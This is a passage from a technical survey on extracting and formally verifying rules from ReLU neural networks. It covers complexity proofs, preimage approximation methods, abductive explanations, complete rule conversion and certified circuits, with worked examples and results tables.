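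To prove the hardness, Wurm turns a formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements, such as "$a$ is true" or "$b$ is false", to hold. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, from which the network computes

$$v = f(2x - 1), \qquad \bar v = f(1 - 2x)$$

where $f$ replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. A few ReLUs are enough to compute $f$. If $x = 0.8$, then $v = 0.6$ and $\bar v = 0$, so the variable counts as true. At most one of the two values can be positive, so no variable counts as both true and false.

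Each clause gets a unit that adds the three matching values and applies $f$. With $q$ clauses, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(c_1 + \dots + c_q - (q-1)\big)$$

The output reaches 1 only if every clause unit reaches 1, which can happen only if the formula has a solution. The rule "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution.

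This part was expected, because Katz and colleagues had proved in 2017 that finding a violation of a property in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes verifying that the property holds coNP-complete. Wurm extends the result to M-of-N and monotonicity rules, and to questions about whole sets of rules.

A set of rules is consistent if some network obeys all of them. It is exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. Deciding whether a set has either property is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. The rules from a sound extractor should always be consistent, because the network it analysed obeys every rule it accepted. Checking consistency is useful for rules that come from sampling or guesswork.

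The limit on exhaustiveness is stricter. Wurm proved that a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of these three kinds of rule can describe a ReLU network only if the network computes a constant function. A finite set of rules divides the input space into finitely many regions. If the network is not constant, its output varies inside some box that no rule divides further, and a second network could produce different outputs within that box and still satisfy every rule. For example, a network that outputs $x$ satisfies the rule "if $x$ is between 0 and 1, so is the output", but so does one that outputs $x$ at both ends of the interval and a slightly higher value in the middle. Adding rules for smaller intervals doesn't help, because the outputs can differ in the same way within each of those intervals.

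The theorem is about exact numerical outputs, so it limits rules about classes less. The preimage of a class under a ReLU network is a finite union of polyhedra. A finite set of oblique rules can therefore give the class of every input, although the set may be enormous.

Wurm's statement that nobody had yet attempted to verify extracted rules is wrong. Gallant's interval test and VIA had both done this by 1994, and Thrun accepted the robot-arm rules only after VIA had proved them. Two of the surveys Wurm cites, by Hailesilassie and by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, list VIA as a rule-extraction method, which may be why its verification step went unnoticed. Thrun did not analyse the worst-case complexity of this checking, so Wurm's complexity results are unaffected.

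### Searching for the whole preimage

Finding the exact preimage is harder than checking one rule. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, as Marzari, Bicego and colleagues note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). Recent methods therefore approximate the preimage with a set that lies inside it or one that contains it.

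An inner approximation of the preimage is a set of proved rules, since every input in it gives the desired output. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, so it proves the opposite kind of rule, that any input outside it gives some other output. When VIA converges without a contradiction, the remaining input box is a crude outer approximation, because it contains every exception to the rule.

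Dathathri and colleagues build outer approximations by interpolation, working backward one layer at a time. At each layer, they have a condition that covers all activations that might lead to the target output. They also run sampled inputs that do not lead to that output and record their activations at that layer. They then find an interpolant, a simple formula that includes every activation covered by the condition and excludes every recorded one. The interpolant becomes the target for the previous layer.

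They tried this on cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The network's four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The method took less than five minutes per action. The condition for "left" was that at least one of two linear inequalities holds. When the researchers replaced the network with this condition, the controller still achieved the perfect score of 200.

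The proof establishes only that the network pushes right whenever both inequalities fail. The condition is an outer approximation, so it may also include states in which the network pushes right. That score does not prove that the condition and the network always choose the same action.

The short conditions also made further proofs easy. Dathathri and colleagues proved in 0.124 seconds that if each of the four inputs is within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular speed at the next step is at most 0.5. When they tried to prove a limit of 0.3, the solver found a possible counterexample almost immediately.

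The drawback is that the running time grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, although almost linearly with the number of layers.

*PREMAP* describes a method that avoids this by using the linear bounds of current verifiers. In the earlier Clip-and-Verify example, the bound $out \ge x_1 - 0.2$ let the verifier discard the part of the box where $x_1$ is above 0.2. An extractor can keep the same inequality as the rule "if $x_1$ is above 0.2, the output is positive". PREMAP collects regions of this kind. It adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make each region as large as possible, whereas a verifier adjusts them to raise the worst-case output. If the regions cover too little of the preimage, PREMAP splits the input space or a ReLU and repeats the process, as in branch and bound.

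The method can also prove statements about proportions, such as "the network assigns at least 90% of this area to parking lot 1". An ordinary verifier only reports whether a property holds everywhere in the area.

Marzari and colleagues give up proof to get fewer and larger boxes. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on its answers. Each leaf that contains only the desired class is a candidate box. RF-ProVe then draws

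$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

random points from the box and rejects it if the network gives the wrong answer on any of them. In their experiments $R$ is 0.995 and $\delta$ is 0.001, so $n$ is 1,379. If less than 99.5% of a box had the right class, it would pass this test less than once in a thousand times.

They compared the methods on aircraft collision avoidance and three control tasks. Coverage here means the estimated share of the preimage that the pieces cover:

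| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
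| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the easiest task, PREMAP needs no more pieces than RF-ProVe. On the hardest, it needs seven times as many and still covers less.

RF-ProVe resembles Thrun's untested suggestion to take candidate rules from a decision-tree learner, but uses sampling instead of VIA. Without the second round of sampling, the error on the aircraft-formation task rises from 0.3% to 3.4%. Even so, a box with 0.3% wrong inputs is a false rule by Thrun's standard, and the result doesn't show where in the box those inputs are.

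*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses an approximate search of this kind to guide the training of a network meant to certify safety, and a separate formal verifier to provide the final guarantee.

Proved inner approximations can now be computed for image classifiers. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved PREMAP and tested it on traffic signs partly hidden by a rectangular patch whose pixels can take any colour. A test succeeded if PREMAP covered, within ten minutes, at least 90% of the patch colourings that leave the classification unchanged. The improved version succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, up from 50% and 36%.

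Björklund and colleagues mainly use these regions to measure how much of the space of possible patches is safe. The regions are not readable as rules, because a patch of six by six pixels with three colour values per pixel has 108 variables, and every inequality can involve all of them.

### Explaining a single decision

An extractor can narrow the task by explaining one decision instead of a whole class. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, if held at their values, keep the network's answer the same however the other features vary, either over their full ranges or within a chosen distance. It is minimal if none of its features can be left out.

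This is also a rule whose condition is a box, but the box is built around a particular case. Thrun's growing search works similarly when it starts from one input and removes bounds. Abductive explanations simplify the search because each feature is either fixed or free.

*VeriX* (2022) describes how to use a verifier to find a set of fixed features that makes the network's answer certain. The program goes through the features once, freeing each in turn and using the verifier to check whether the answer is still certain. If so, the feature stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again.

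Craven's network with five true-or-false inputs shows the steps. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the answer is "yes" when the net input is above zero. Suppose inputs 1, 2 and 4 are true and the others false, which gives a net input of 1:

- Freeing input 1 could lower the net input to −5, so it stays fixed.
- Freeing input 2 could lower it to −3, so it stays fixed too.
- Freeing input 3 can only raise it, and input 4 has no effect, so both become free.
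- Freeing input 5 could lower it to −3, so it stays fixed.

The explanation is that inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false, which is the rule Craven gave for this network.

One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make the answer less certain, so a feature that the program could not free early on cannot become free later. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the features. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are true and the others false, different orders give the explanations {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 5}. All three are correct, so a single explanation may not be the only reason for the decision.

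The verifier has to be sound for the explanation to be sufficient. If it is also complete, the explanation is minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped. With an incomplete verifier such as VIA, the program may keep features it could have dropped, but the explanation is still sufficient.

Running time is the main obstacle. The method makes one verification query per feature, so a 32 by 32 pixel image requires 1,024 queries if each pixel counts as a feature. At ten seconds per query, explaining one classification would take almost three hours.

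Researchers have tried to reduce this computation in several ways. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller abstract one whose sufficient explanations are also sufficient for the original. These explanations may contain unnecessary features, so the method gradually enlarges the abstract network and removes features until the explanation is minimal for the original too.

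*FAME* (2026) uses abstract interpretation instead of exact verification, and reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+. It also bounds how much larger its explanations are than truly minimal ones. The method produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

None of these methods describes the network as a whole, so the user has to run the method again to learn how the network treats a different case.

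### Converting the whole network into rules

If the inputs are categories, an extractor can describe a small network completely. *NN2Rules* gives a toy example of a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or unripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The network has two ReLUs and a sigmoid output, and it reduces to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

The method works forward through the network. For each ReLU in the first layer, it finds the combinations of categories that switch the unit on or off. Under each combination, the unit's output is either 0 or a known linear function of the inputs. For a later unit, the method combines the conditions of all the units that feed it, adds up their linear functions and repeats the search. At the output, it keeps the combinations for which the answer is "yes". Every step is exact if the hidden units are ReLUs, so the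 rules match the network on every input.

The restrictions are severe. Every input must be categorical, so the researchers divided numerical features such as age into three ranges before training the network. The output has only two classes, and the networks they tested had hidden layers of six and three units. The largest of their four datasets allows 108,864 different inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them.

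Even so, the rule sets were long. The researchers also tried keeping only rules that apply to at least one training example. The table compares this shorter set with a tree from a simple version of Trepan, which learns from the network's answers to the training examples:

| Dataset | All rules | Shorter set | Fidelity of shorter set | Fidelity of tree | Shorter set, network's errors only | Tree, network's errors only |
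|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Car evaluation | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

The two columns on the right count only test cases that the network classified wrongly. The full rule sets have 100% fidelity throughout.

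For income, the researchers could drop more than 95% of the rules with almost no loss. For nursery admission, they dropped only 38 of 280, and the remaining rules still reproduced barely half of the network's errors. The percentages for nursery admission and car evaluation are rough, since they are consistent with totals of only 32 and 13 errors. But they show that average agreement can be high even when agreement is poor on the network's errors, which are the cases that someone looking for faults most wants to understand.

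### Proofs about what happens inside

All these rules relate inputs to outputs without explaining the hidden units. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the hidden units by identifying circuits, the parts of a network that produce a certain behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually fix the activations of everything outside it and check whether the output stays about the same on a sample of inputs.

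Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof. If $f$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else fixed, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference, they require

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ in a continuous region, for instance all small changes to a set of images. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a standard verifier then checks that the outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. It is the same device as Wurm's two copies for monotonicity rules.

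Setting the other units to zero is also open to criticism, since it may create a state the network never reaches. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the other units may take any activations that inputs from the region can produce. The two copies then need separate inputs, one for the circuit and one to generate the activations outside it.

A useful circuit should also be small, and this is harder to ensure than with explanations of single decisions. Suppose six components have the outputs

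$$x_2, \quad x_1, \quad x_1, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad 0$$

where $\oplus$ means exclusive-or, and the network combines all six by exclusive-or. Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is $x_2$. The first three components also give $x_2$, and removing any one of them gives the wrong answer. A search that removes one component at a time would stop there. But removing the second and third together leaves the first component, which gives the right answer alone.

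This can't happen with features, because freeing more of them never restores certainty. Hadad and colleagues identify a similar condition for circuits, called monotonicity. When it holds, searches that remove one component at a time give stronger guarantees.

Weaker guarantees need far fewer verification queries. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search takes on the order of $\log n$ queries but ensures only that the circuit contains at least one necessary component. Ensuring that every component is necessary takes on the order of $n^2$ queries.

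The method was tested on image classifiers with alpha-beta-CROWN as the verifier. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input, whereas the certified circuits matched it throughout the chosen region.

A certified circuit shows which parts of the network are enough to produce its behaviour in that region, which no input-output rule can do. It doesn't show what those parts compute.

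Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) connected proof with understanding more directly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Testing every possible list gives a model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the proof is long because it covers each case separately. An account of how the model works can replace many cases with one argument. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. Small errors with no apparent structure were a major obstacle, because their worst cases add up.

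### Is a proof an explanation?

Thrun's remark that networks are "their own best description" is true of some of these examples, if the best description is the shortest exact one. The income network has 41 input units and 277 weights and biases, compared with 12,802 rules. The robot-arm network has five inputs and 54 weights and biases, yet 10,000 rules did not cover its whole input space. Thrun added that symbolic rules "might not be appropriate" for describing complex networks.

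A long list of rules explains a prediction better than the 277 numbers that describe the network, even though the numbers are a shorter description. If the network predicts a high income for a certain person, a reader needs only the rule that matches that person, and can also see from it which features the prediction did not depend on. With the numbers, the reader has to do the calculation and gets only the answer for that person.

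A computer can also use rules that nobody reads. Dathathri and colleagues approximated the states in which a swimming robot's network might command a large force, and used the result to build a monitor for noisy sensor readings. Each check took 0.14 seconds on average. The approximation must be correct and simple enough to check quickly, but a person doesn't have to understand it.

People who have to judge a network need something shorter, and they usually get it by giving up proof. The results for nursery admission and car evaluation are a good reason to be cautious about this. A tree that agrees with the network in 95% of cases may be a fair summary, but it is weak evidence about any particular decision, especially an unusual or mistaken one. RF-ProVe's error limit is more informative than an average over test cases because it applies to each box, but it doesn't guarantee anything about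 a single input.

The two aims don't always conflict. The cart-pole condition is short and has been proved, probably because the network had learned a simple strategy. No extraction method can make a complicated function simple, so a complete, exact and readable set of rules probably doesn't exist for most large networks.

A partial set may still be useful, and Thrun's idea of checking a decision tree's rules suggests one way to get it. A tree with 15 yes-or-no questions, the limit Craven and Shavlik set for Trepan, has 16 leaves, so a verifier could test it with only 16 queries. Many leaves would fail near the class boundary, but each failure could come with a counterexample, and the program could then shrink the leaf until a proof succeeds. The result would be a short tree that marks where its answers are proved and where they are only likely.

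These experiments don't show whether people would understand such a tree. The NN2Rules researchers measure comprehensibility by the number of rules, and Marzari and colleagues measure compactness by the number of boxes. Both are easy to count, but neither measures whether a reader could predict what the network will do.
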